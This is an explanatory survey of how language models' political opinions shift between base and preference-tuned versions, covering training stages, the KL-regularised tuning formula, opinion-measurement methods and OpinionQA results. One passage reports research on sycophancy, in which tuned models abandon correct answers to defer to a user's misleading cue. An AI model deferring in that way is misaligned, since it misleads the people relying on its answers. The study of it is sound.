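# How the opinions and values of language models change between base and preference-tuned versions

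## Base models, tuned models and what "latent" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To make a chat assistant, developers first train the network to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on example answers and on judgements about which answers are better. The result is a tuned model, also called an aligned, chat or instruct model.

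A tuned model's answers to a few hundred questions about immigration, abortion or the death penalty will lean, or avoid leaning, in a fairly regular pattern. That pattern, taken across many topics, is the model's value profile. It is a distribution of answers under a stated prompt and does not establish whether the model believes anything. The pattern could come from the text that the base model learned to predict, from the later training, or from some mixture. A developer who dislikes a lean needs to know which, because the first source would call for changing the corpus and the second for changing the example answers or the instructions for annotators.

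### From text prediction to assistant

Pretraining corpora consist largely of web pages, along with textbooks, academic papers, code and synthetic text, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating base models. The corpus for Qwen2.5, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, contained 18 trillion tokens, as the Qwen Team reports in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Such a corpus contains its writers' opinions in proportion to how much they wrote and how much of it the developer kept. The Qwen Team judged that e-commerce, social media and entertainment were overrepresented on the web, and reduced their share in favour of technology, science and academic research. The stated aim was to improve quality, but the filtering could also change the mix of political opinions in the corpus, because many people argue about politics on social media and academics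 are not a cross-section of the public.

Some developers treat a late part of pretraining as a separate stage, called mid-training, in which they train the model on a smaller and usually more specialised set of text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with the response the model should give, and trains the model to make that response more probable. Qwen2.5 was trained on more than a million such examples. The examples reflect the choices of whoever wrote the responses, often another model. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two popular public datasets. In WildChat, ordinary users wrote the prompts and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. For Alpaca, an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated roughly 52,000 examples, starting from 175 written by people. Fine-tuning a base model on either dataset teaches it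 to imitate an OpenAI model's answers, including the opinions they express.

The last stage is preference optimisation. In the classic version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called PPO, then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes these steps and introduces an alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO has the same objective but skips the separate reward model and trains the language model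 directly on the comparisons.

Here annotators and the people who instruct them make the choices. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, say that bias can enter through the curation of the data, the annotation guidelines, and the selection and pay of annotators. They note that most RLHF studies of the time recruited annotators only in the United States, or in the United States and Southeast Asia, and that pairs of annotators agreed 68% of the time in one study and 72% in another. Guidelines can also address politics explicitly. For its reward model, the Qwen Team told labellers to favour responses free of bias on gender, race, nationality and politics, but someone still has to decide what counts as an unbiased answer on a subject such as immigration.

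### One question, two kinds of model

Bhatia and colleagues use the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Given only those words, a base model computes what text would probably come next. The question might be the headline of a newspaper column, followed by a paragraph of argument; an item in a questionnaire, followed by the next item; or a forum post, followed by an angry reply. A hundred samples from the model could include all of these continuations, none of which is an answer to the person who typed the question. A tuned model treats the same words as a request and replies to it, perhaps with considerations on each side or a case for open borders.

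Bhatia and colleagues add the word "Response:" after the question, which makes an answer the natural continuation for a base model and allows its output to be compared with a tuned model's. GPT-4o then classifies the stance of each response as support, neutral or oppose. In the paper's opening example, the base model's response to the immigration question is neutral and the final model's is supportive.

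A base model's output varies with the kind of prompt it receives. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the base model receives a Reddit thread (title, original post, earlier comments) that ends with a username and a colon, and it writes that user's next comment. Chat formatting, however, can fail completely. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given prompts with the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

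A model's clear answer doesn't necessarily reflect an opinion. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of the open model OLMo answered "no" to political questions in all 1,222 cases. This reflects a tendency to answer "no" to yes/no questions rather than a set of political views.

### What preference training does to the odds

The objective used in preference optimisation affects how much of a tuned model's value profile comes from the starting model. It rewards responses that the reward model scores highly and penalises the tuned model for moving away from a fixed reference model. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and the reference model, which is zero when they give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. A large β keeps the tuned model close to where it started.

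Write p_ref(y) for the probability that the reference model gives a response y to some prompt, and r(y) for the reward. The distribution that maximises the objective is

p_tuned(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivation is short, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives it in full. Write the objective as a sum over all responses, add the constraint that the probabilities sum to one (with multiplier λ), and differentiate with respect to the probability p(y) of a single response. At the maximum,

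r(y) − β · (log[p(y)/p_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, this rearranges to log p(y) = log p_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

Now suppose that only two answers are in play, "support" and "oppose". Divide the formula for one by the formula for the other. Z cancels, and after taking logarithms what remains is

log[p_tuned(support)/p_tuned(oppose)] = log[p_ref(support)/p_ref(oppose)] + [r(support) − r(oppose)]/β

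The tuned model's log-odds equal the starting model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In principle, one could use this sum to calculate how much of a value profile comes from pretraining and how much from tuning.

If two answers receive the same reward, their odds stay as they were in the reference model whatever the value of β, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. An annotation process that favors neither of two political positions therefore preserves whatever lean was there before. Small differences in reward have large effects. A gap equal to β multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a gap of three times β multiplies them by about 20. A response a million times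 less likely than its rival needs a reward advantage of nearly 14 times β to become equally likely. In this sense, tuning reweights what the starting model already makes possible. The formula does not establish the superficial alignment hypothesis, a much stronger claim that knowledge and ability come almost wholly from pretraining and that tuning mainly selects a style and format.

In free text, "support" covers thousands of possible responses. The formula holds for any two responses, but the odds of a supportive response over an opposing one depend on all the rewards in both groups. If annotators care only about tone, and the supportive responses happen to be more polite, the model will move towards support even though nobody rewarded the position.

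In the standard pipeline, the reference model is the SFT model and not the raw base model, as Rafailov and colleagues specify, so the formula covers only the last step, preference optimisation. The SFT loss contains no penalty for moving away from the base model, and it pulls the model towards the example responses for as long as the developer keeps training. An opinion that was rare in the base model can therefore become common during SFT, and preference optimisation then starts from a model in which it is already common.

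Nor is the reward a purely outside influence. Developers usually build the reward model out of a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models differ in their values according to the base model underneath, even with identical preference data. Some of pretraining thus comes back in through the term that was supposed to represent the annotators. (Readers who go to that paper should know that its β is upside down: the formula there has exp(β·r), so a larger β means a weaker hold.)

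All of this describes the optimum of the objective, which a real training run may never reach. PPO is only an approximate optimiser. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that in practice an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. *ARMOR* (2026) reset the reference model to the current best model, and even with β raised to 0.1, the run improved briefly and then became unstable. If β is zero, the objective does not depend on the starting model, and its optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer. SimPO, a relative of DPO, also has no reference model.

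Bhatia and colleagues found that with PPO, a larger β kept the model's stances closer to those of the SFT model, as the formula predicts. With DPO, they report that smaller values of β went with less movement, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts at the optimum. Training that stops well short of the optimum might explain this result, since β also scales the size of DPO's updates, but they present it as the normal effect of the parameter.

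### Three senses of "latent"

A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, however small. If tuning reweights those probabilities, then anything a tuned model expresses was in some sense latent in the base model, but that claim is nearly trivial. It is worth checking only if "latent" means something more, and people use the word in three different senses.

A value is latent by default if the base model already expresses it under a plain prompt. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports a partial example, in which base models leaned towards Biden over Trump and their tuned versions leaned further.

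A value is latent on prompting if some prompt leads the base model to express it without any change to the weights. It is latent in representation if a researcher can detect it in the base model's internal activity, whether or not it appears in the output.

Support for immigration can be latent in one sense but not the other. In the example from Bhatia and colleagues, the base model's response was neutral, so support was not latent by default. But if the same question came at the end of a forum thread full of people who favour immigration, a competent text predictor should write another comment like theirs, so support is latent on prompting. Opposition is also latent on prompting, since a hostile thread should produce it. Because a base model can produce both positions, its ability to produce one of them does not explain why the tuned model expresses that one.

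Testing whether something is latent in representation takes a different kind of experiment. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how models abandon a correct answer because of a misleading cue, such as a user who says he believes the answer is C. This is a disposition to defer rather than a political opinion, but the same logic applies. By default, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave in to cues on only 11 prompts, compared with about 5,950 for the tuned version.

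The team then gave the base models the prompts on which the tuned versions had given in to the cue or resisted it, and tested whether a probe could separate the two groups using the base models' internal activity. As a control, they repeated the test without the cue, because differences in question difficulty alone might separate the groups. They scored the separation on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In four of the five model families, the cue improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.09 on average, though the gain was 0.17 for the explicit suggestion from a user. So the base models did not defer to users by default, but their internal activity contained a faint signal of deference. The models may not use that signal, even though a probe can detect it.

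### Why "base" is not a clean category

The fifth family in that study, Qwen2.5, broke the pattern. Its base model gave in on 5,580 prompts, while its tuned version gave in on 3,680. Gupta and colleagues point to the pretraining data as a possible reason but note that their comparison cannot test this.

According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the developers used tuned models from the previous generation to score the pretraining text for quality and sort it into domains for rebalancing. A tuned model also generated some of the text, particularly in mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a reward model filtered that text. So annotators' preferences from the previous generation influenced the new corpus before fine-tuning began.

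Other developers do similar things. The pretraining mix in *K2-V2* (2025) includes roughly 950 billion words of question-and-answer pairs that a tuned Mistral model generated from existing documents. Tencent made instruction-and-response pairs for pretraining *Hunyuan-Large* (2024). For the Portuguese models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), tuned Qwen2.5 models wrote the synthetic part of the corpus, so one company's tuning carries over into another group's base model. Web data also contains chatbot text that people have posted since 2022, which developers can include without intending to.

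A comparison of base and tuned versions attributes all of the base model's values to pretraining, including any it learned from text generated by earlier assistants. The comparison can therefore understate how much tuning has contributed over successive generations of models. It is unclear how much opinion is passed on this way, though synthetic text about algebra presumably carries little.

An older base model would avoid the problem, but few are left to study. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean example, the last available model of its family without reinforcement learning, and warns that newer base models such as Llama or Mistral may have been trained on other models' output. Closed developers seldom release base checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Even the Qwen Team, which published base models in seven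 sizes, offers its Turbo and Plus models only as a hosted service. Published base models can also be hard to access in practice. The political-bias study that found OLMo answering "no" to everything had to leave out the base version of Llama's 405-billion-parameter model because no serverless hosting service offered it.

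## How an opinion is read from a base model and from an assistant

To compare the opinions of a base model and its tuned version, researchers must convert the output of both into the same kind of data, usually a distribution over a few positions on an issue. One of the two main methods uses the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters of a multiple-choice question. The other lets the model write freely and has a second model label the stance of the text. Both methods lose information when a base model fails to answer or a tuned model refuses, so part of a measured change in opinion may come from the method.

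### Probabilities over answer letters

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set out the letter method, which later studies adopted. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The prompt contains a question, lettered options and the word "Answer:", so a letter is the natural next token.

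Suppose a question has four real options, A to D, plus E for "Refused", and a model gives the five letters probabilities of 0.06, 0.12, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.05. The researcher ignores the other 0.65, which goes to tokens that aren't answer letters, such as the first word of a sentence. To get the model's opinion distribution, the researcher sets E aside and divides the other four probabilities by their sum, 0.30, which gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The refusal rate is E's share of the five letters' total probability, 0.05/0.35, or about 14%.

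A base model can put much of its probability on tokens other than the answer letters. Santurkar and colleagues added up the probability that their nine models gave to the letters and found that it was typically at least 30% on average, and notably higher in tuned models. At 30%, the opinion distribution leaves out the other 70% of the model's probability. Some of the probabilities were estimates, because the companies' interfaces returned only the most likely tokens (100 from OpenAI, 10 from AI21 Labs). If a letter was missing from the list, the researchers gave it the highest probability it could have had.

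Refusals are hard to interpret too. People refused 1.5% of the OpinionQA questions. The four base models put between 13% and 21% of their probability on the refusal option, while three of OpenAI's larger tuned models put less than 4% there. The base models' figures probably reflect a good deal of guessing, since a model that chose among five letters at random would pick the refusal option 20% of the time. The gap therefore may not mean that base models are more reluctant than assistants to give opinions.

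Tuned models cause a different problem, since their replies often don't begin with a letter. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared each model's most probable first letter with its written answer, using six tuned models and 414 OpinionQA questions. Among the Llama 2 chat models, the two disagreed 66.2% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 13.3% at 70 billion. A model might open with "Sure" or explain that it can't discuss the subject, and in either case the first-position letter probabilities describe an answer the model never gives. The smallest Llama 2 model refused as many as 51.4% of the questions in its written replies. A refusal written as a sentence adds nothing to the probability of the letter E, so the letter method can miss it.

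Adding an example to the prompt is a common way to get a base model to answer in the right format, but it can make first-token probabilities a worse guide to the written answer. When Wang and colleagues illustrated the format with "Answer: C", the 70-billion-parameter model's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly. In further tests with altered prompts, *Look at the Text* (2024) found that tuned models' written answers were more stable than their first-token probabilities, except in one Mistral model, where the two usually matched and were about equally stable.

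### Free text and a judge

In the second method, the researcher asks an open question, samples one or more responses, has a judge model label each with a stance from a list, and counts the labels. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. The method suits assistants because people mostly use them by asking questions and reading the replies.

How accurately a model labels opinions depends on the task. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to decide whether responses agreed with a political statement, and compared its labels with human labels for 200 responses. Its labels matched the human ones for 99% of one model's responses and 100% of the other's. Those responses came from tuned models that were instructed to take a clear stance, which makes them especially easy to label. Grading the strength of a stance is harder. In *How Identity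 and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three judge models correlated with human ratings at only 0.63 on 100 responses.

Even if a judge classified every response correctly, the middle category would be hard to interpret because it combines different kinds of response. Röttger and colleagues used "neither" for refusals, arguments for both sides and anything else without a clear position. The category would include a base model's response if it followed a question about immigration with another survey question, as well as a tuned model's careful account of the case for and against. The two models could therefore have the same share of "neither" responses even though they responded very differently.

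Researchers can drop responses that take no stance, but dropping many of them can change the result substantially. A tuned model asked ten times about open borders might refuse eight times and support them twice. Its support is 20% if refusals count and 100% if they are dropped. The same percentages apply to a base model that goes off topic eight times instead of refusing.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, show how much of a base model's output a study may have to discard. They tested eleven Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, including five pairs of base and tuned versions, on four survey experiments. In each, respondents read short descriptions of imaginary people and rated them on a numbered scale, for instance on how likely they would be to hire each person. The researchers sampled short texts from the models and searched them for a rating. Depending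 on the task and model, between 6.7% and 77.4% of the base models' responses were unusable, compared with 0% to 13.7% for the tuned models. Size didn't help, as more than half of the base Llama-70B's responses were unusable in every task. Many of the unusable responses listed several options.

The usable answers weren't always meaningful either. In one task, people judged whether a worker's pay was fair, on an eleven-point scale. They rated a monthly salary of €13,600 about three points closer to "unfairly high" than a salary of €4,800. The same difference in pay changed the five base models' ratings by at most 0.17 points, and four of them showed practically no change. The tuned models' ratings changed by between 0.02 and 1.99 points. In the hiring task, some base models came closer to people's ratings. A college degree raised people's ratings by 1.09 points and those of the two Qwen base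 models by about 0.74, but barely changed those of the Mistral and Llama base models. A number in the right format is therefore weak evidence that the model's answer depended on what the question described.

### The OpinionQA score

Once they have a distribution for the model, Santurkar and colleagues compare it with the distribution of human answers, either for the whole US population or for one of 60 demographic groups. For a single question, the score is

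score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options, leaving out refusal, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The overall score is the average over all questions. To find W, place the options in order, one step apart, and work out the cheapest way to move probability from place to place until one distribution becomes the other. Moving all of it by one step costs 1, so the largest possible distance is N − 1 and the score always lies between 0 and 1. They chose this distance because it respects the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" should score better than one that answers "not at all", and many other measures of difference would treat the two models alike.

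W is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals at each option, starting from the first. Suppose that people's answers to a question with four options are distributed (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3). A base model with no preference gives 0.25 to each option, while a tuned model always picks the third.

| | Running totals after options 1, 2 and 3 | W | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
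| Humans | 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 | | |
| Base model, uniform | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.40 | 0.867 |
| Tuned model, always the third option | 0, 0, 1 | 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.767 |

The model with no opinion scores higher than the one that picks the most common human answer. This follows from what the formula measures, which is how well a model reproduces the whole spread of opinion in a population. A model that always gives one answer loses points for every person who gives a different one. A score can therefore fall after tuning just because the model puts more probability on one answer, whichever answer that is. According to Santurkar and colleagues, text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's tuned models, put most of its probability on a single option, so its low score on OpinionQA can't be read simply as a political shift.

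How the human group answers also affects the score. If everyone in the group chose the third option, the tuned model in the example would score 1 and the uniform model would drop to 0.667. The uniform model looks more representative of the first group only because that group is more divided.

### What is left after shuffling the options

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested how much this problem affects real models in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They used the letter method to survey 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

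The first test used base models and kept the census's own order of options. It measured entropy, normalised to be 1 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 0 when it puts all of it on one. People divide almost evenly on the question about their sex, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each model, however, had about the same entropy on both questions. Entropy varied far more between models than between questions, and it rose with model size, which suggested that something other than the content of the questions was driving the answers.

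Much of the explanation was that models favoured the option labelled A. The researchers put the options in every possible order (or a large sample of orders, for the longer questions) and measured how much more often than chance each model chose A. All the models showed a substantial bias, which was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer and about as strong in tuned models as in base models. To find out why, the researchers replaced the label B with I, another letter that often begins an English sentence, and small models began to favour I. Using labels such as R, S and N reduced this bias somewhat but made the models more sensitive to an option's position in the list.

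Averaging a model's answers over all the orders cancels such biases. After this averaging, base models of every size gave almost perfectly uniform answers to every question. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

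A uniform average across answer orders can arise in two ways. The model may give every option the same probability in each order, or it may always pick A, which selects each answer equally often as the order changes. Neither shows that the base model contains no opinions, since it may have some that only other prompts would bring out. The result shows that this method couldn't find an opinion, or a fact about the population, under a plain prompt.

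The researchers repeated their census analysis on the Pew polls behind OpinionQA and on two international collections of opinion questions, leaving out OpenAI's models because of the cost. All the models they tested were again closer to random answers than to any human group. The opinion questions are a useful check because a language model has no sex or health insurance, so an even split is a defensible answer to census questions about them.

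This explains why the alignment scores follow the entropy of the human group. If a model's answers are close to uniform on every question, it best matches the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. In the Pew polls, the answers furthest from uniform come from people aged 65 or over among the age groups, and from widowed people among the marital status groups. Santurkar and colleagues had singled out both as poorly represented. This pattern would appear even if the model had learned nothing about any of the groups, so it does not show that the training data contained too little text by older people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after tuning could be an artefact of answer biases.

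That last suggestion is less certain. Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with reordered options and other prompt templates, and reported that their results held. Also, three large tuned models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models) didn't follow the entropy pattern before the options were shuffled, so tuning may give some models a preference that the letter method can detect.

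### Forced choice against open answers

Shuffling the options corrects for the effect of their order, but the model must still choose one of them. Röttger and colleagues studied this constraint with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on a left–right and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier papers that used the test on language models, 10 of which had pushed the models to pick an answer.

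Ten tuned models first received the statements and the four options without being required to choose one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers at all. Mistral 7B gave valid answers most often, 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid responses, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 presented arguments for both sides, and only six were outright refusals.

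The researchers then added pressure to the prompts, ranging from "You have to pick one of the four options" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose his job and his grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 complied at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompts included threats. Results from such prompts therefore describe how a model behaves under a particular kind of pressure, and the kinds that work vary between models.

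Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Under a forcing prompt, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements across ten paraphrases of the question, such as asking for its "view" or its "thoughts". The paraphrases moved its overall position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

Finally, they asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about each statement, for example in a blog post. These prompts still told the models to agree or disagree, so the main difference was that the models wrote a text instead of choosing an option. GPT-3.5 changed its majority answer on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. This looks more like a general habit of agreeing with listed statements, or of disagreeing in essays, than a second set of political views. Still, most of the changes moved the models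 to the right on economic questions and in a libertarian direction on social ones. The written answers were slightly more stable across prompts, but GPT-3.5 still took both sides on 13 statements and Mistral on 10.

Röttger and colleagues tested no base models, and the models they did test are now old. Later studies of answer format have had mixed results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which cultural differences became stronger without fixed options and another in which models were fairly consistent across the two formats. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how far models gave way to a user, using both fixed options and open restatements of their view, and found that the effect of format depends on what is measured. Different formats ranked the models in much the same order when the user had merely stated an opinion, with correlations of 0.78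 to 0.93, but the correlations fell to between 0.30 and 0.63 when the user had disputed the model's answer.

Researchers still use forced choice because it requires few resources and makes large comparisons easy. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on these grounds and adds that models lean in the same direction on different political questionnaires. But agreement among questionnaires can't show that a model would lean the same way in an essay. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) is more cautious. It uses a five-point scale for precise comparisons and repeats some of its experiments with open text.

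### Controls for a fair comparison

Comparing base and tuned models requires a matched pair, in which the tuned model was trained from that base model. Such pairs are less common than one might expect. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came from code-davinci-002, so the difference between it and the base model davinci combines the effects of tuning and of different pretraining. Weeber and colleagues could not pair their largest Qwen model with its base version because the developer never published it.

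Both models should also receive the same prompt, which is awkward because they work best with different formats. Weeber and colleagues ended the base models' prompts with "My response number is" and gave the tuned models a separate instruction in chat format. Chat markers can make a base model produce gibberish, while plain text is not the format a tuned model was trained to answer in. One solution is to run the tuned model in both formats. Researchers can then compare its plain-text answers with the base model's, and measure the effect of the chat format by comparing the tuned model's two sets of answers.

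The options need shuffling, or at least reversing. A random order would be confusing on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so researchers often reverse the scale for half of the samples. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested reversal on the small tuned model Phi-3-mini and found that it shifted the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That model favoured options late in the list, whereas the models in the census study favoured A, so no standard correction works for every model. Reversal also can't remove a preference for the middle of a scale, because the middle option stays where it is.

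Yes/no questions need a similar check, as *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current tuned models still have extreme preferences for one of the two words. To correct for this, a researcher can ask both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, then average the results. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports that averaging works only partly when one of the answers is stuck at 0% or 100%. A model that says "no" to everything, as the base version of OLMo did, would appear perfectly balanced.

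A random-answer reference shows how much of a model's score could come from guessing, but it has to concentrate its answers as much as the model does. In the worked example, an even spread over the four options scores 0.867, the same as the base model. A guesser that picks one option at random and always gives it scores 0.60 on average. The tuned model scores 0.767, which is lower than the base model but well above the single-option guesser, the reference it most resembles.

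Refusals should be counted separately from neutral answers and from responses in the wrong format. They depend on the prompt as well as the model. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer a policy question when the prompt gave them no particular motive, whereas Claude 3 Haiku failed only when the prompt encouraged it to reason as a partisan. Dropping those cases without counting them would have left a different selection of answers in each condition, and that difference could have been mistaken for a change of opinion.

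## What opinion surveys show before and after tuning

Surveys of language models point to two changes after tuning. A model's answers come to resemble those of a different group of people, and the model puts nearly all the probability on a single answer where the base model divided it among several. The two changes often occur together, and the usual scores combine them. For example, a model that goes from an even split on Joe Biden to approving of him 99% of the time has moved towards Democrats, but it has also become more one-sided than they are.

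### The OpinionQA results

The best-known results come from OpinionQA, the set of 1,498 Pew questions described in the previous section. Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 groups of Americans, defined by characteristics such as age, income, religion and party. The four base models were OpenAI's ada and davinci and AI21 Labs' j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The five tuned models were AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta and OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

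No model represented the US public well. Even the least typical of the 60 groups answered more like the whole population than any model did. Most models differed from the general public about as much as Democrats differ from Republicans on climate change.

The table shows how closely the answers of six models match those of five ideological groups. A score of 1 would mean an exact match.

| Group | j1-grande | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | ada | text-ada-001 (tuned) | davinci | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
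|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.805 | 0.778 | 0.811 | 0.702 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.707 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.706 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.798 | 0.696 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.688 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The last two columns, which people often cite as evidence that tuning made models liberal, show that text-davinci-003 resembles both the very conservative and the very liberal group less than davinci does. The score with the very conservative group falls from 0.772 to 0.661, and the score with the very liberal group falls from 0.768 to 0.711. Davinci scores almost the same with both groups, while text-davinci-003 scores 0.050 higher with the very liberal group.

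On a question with four options, a model that moves a third of its probability one option further from the group's answers loses 0.111, the size of the conservative drop. The 0.050 gap between the two groups is less than half of that.

Scores also fall and change order when people are grouped by education or religion. Between davinci and text-davinci-003, the score for people who did not finish high school drops from 0.801 to 0.684, and the score for postgraduates drops from 0.775 to 0.716. The score for Protestants drops from 0.787 to 0.694, and the score for atheists drops from 0.759 to 0.713. In both comparisons, the group that davinci matched better has the lower score with text-davinci-003.

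Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's tuned models most resemble groups similar to the annotators OpenAI described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young, college-educated, and Southeast Asian or White. They don't claim to have determined the annotators' opinions, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or identified the annotators behind its commercial models.

The lean also depends on the topic. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion, for example. To measure how consistent each model was across topics, the researchers found the group it matched best overall and counted the share of topics on which that group was also the best match. Averaged over characteristics such as income and ideology, that share was 0.562 for the base model, davinci, and 0.575 for the tuned model, text-davinci-003, so the two were about equally consistent.

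### Which models are true pairs

Text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002, which descends from code-davinci-002, so davinci is not the base version of text-davinci-003. The two columns still fairly compare two products that OpenAI sold, but the difference between them can't measure how much tuning changed the model's opinions.

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 avoids some of this problem, since the second is a revision of the first. The score with very conservative respondents falls from 0.734 to 0.661 and the score with very liberal respondents falls from 0.761 to 0.711, so the gap widens from 0.027 to 0.050. But both models are tuned, so this comparison covers only changes made after the initial tuning.

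Santurkar and colleagues describe only one of the tuned models, AI21's instruction-tuned j1-grande-v2-beta, as a version of a base model in the study, j1-grande. They warn, however, that AI21's documentation is incomplete and that j1-grande may itself have had some instruction tuning.

In this pair, the score with the very conservative falls by 0.027 and the score with the very liberal rises by 0.002. The score with Republicans falls from 0.797 to 0.776, and the score with Democrats rises from 0.792 to 0.795. The model shifts towards liberals without a large drop across all groups. Moderates remain the best match, which is probably why Santurkar and colleagues say that this model behaves much like the base models. This pair is the cleanest evidence in OpinionQA for a change of direction, and the change is about half the size of the one between davinci and text-davinci-003.

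OpenAI's smallest models show nearly the reverse. The text-ada-001 model scores about 0.10 to 0.12 lower than ada with every ideological group, but still matches conservatives better than liberals. If ada is its base, which the paper doesn't state, then tuning considerably lowered the model's agreement with every group but hardly changed its political leaning.

### When a loss of spread reorders the groups

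A model's best-matching group can change even if the model favours the same answer before and after tuning. Suppose 45% of conservatives and 70% of liberals choose "support" on a question where the only other option is "oppose". With two options, the OpinionQA score is 1 minus the difference between the model's share and the group's.

A base model that assigns 55% probability to "support" scores 0.90 with conservatives and 0.85 with liberals. After tuning, it assigns 99% to "support" and scores 0.46 with conservatives and 0.71 with liberals. Both scores have fallen and the liberal score is now higher, as in the davinci columns, even though "support" was the model's most probable answer both before and after tuning.

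Under the formula for preference optimisation, a small reward advantage is enough to do this. Raising support from 55% to 99% multiplies its odds by 81, which requires a reward advantage of about 4.4 times β. The same advantage for "oppose" would have cut support to about 1.5%, changing the most probable answer as well as the spread. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from group scores alone. They also need to know whether the most probable answer to each question is the same before and after tuning.

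For most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to one option. Santurkar and colleagues therefore adjusted each human group's answer distribution so that nearly all of it fell on the group's most common answer, and compared the model with these adjusted distributions on contentious topics. The model's answers were close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates. The researchers cite its approval of Joe Biden, at over 99%, as an example of caricature, because it gives the majority view among liberals and leaves out the liberals who disagree. If they had looked only at the most common answer, the model would have seemed to represent Democrats extremely well.

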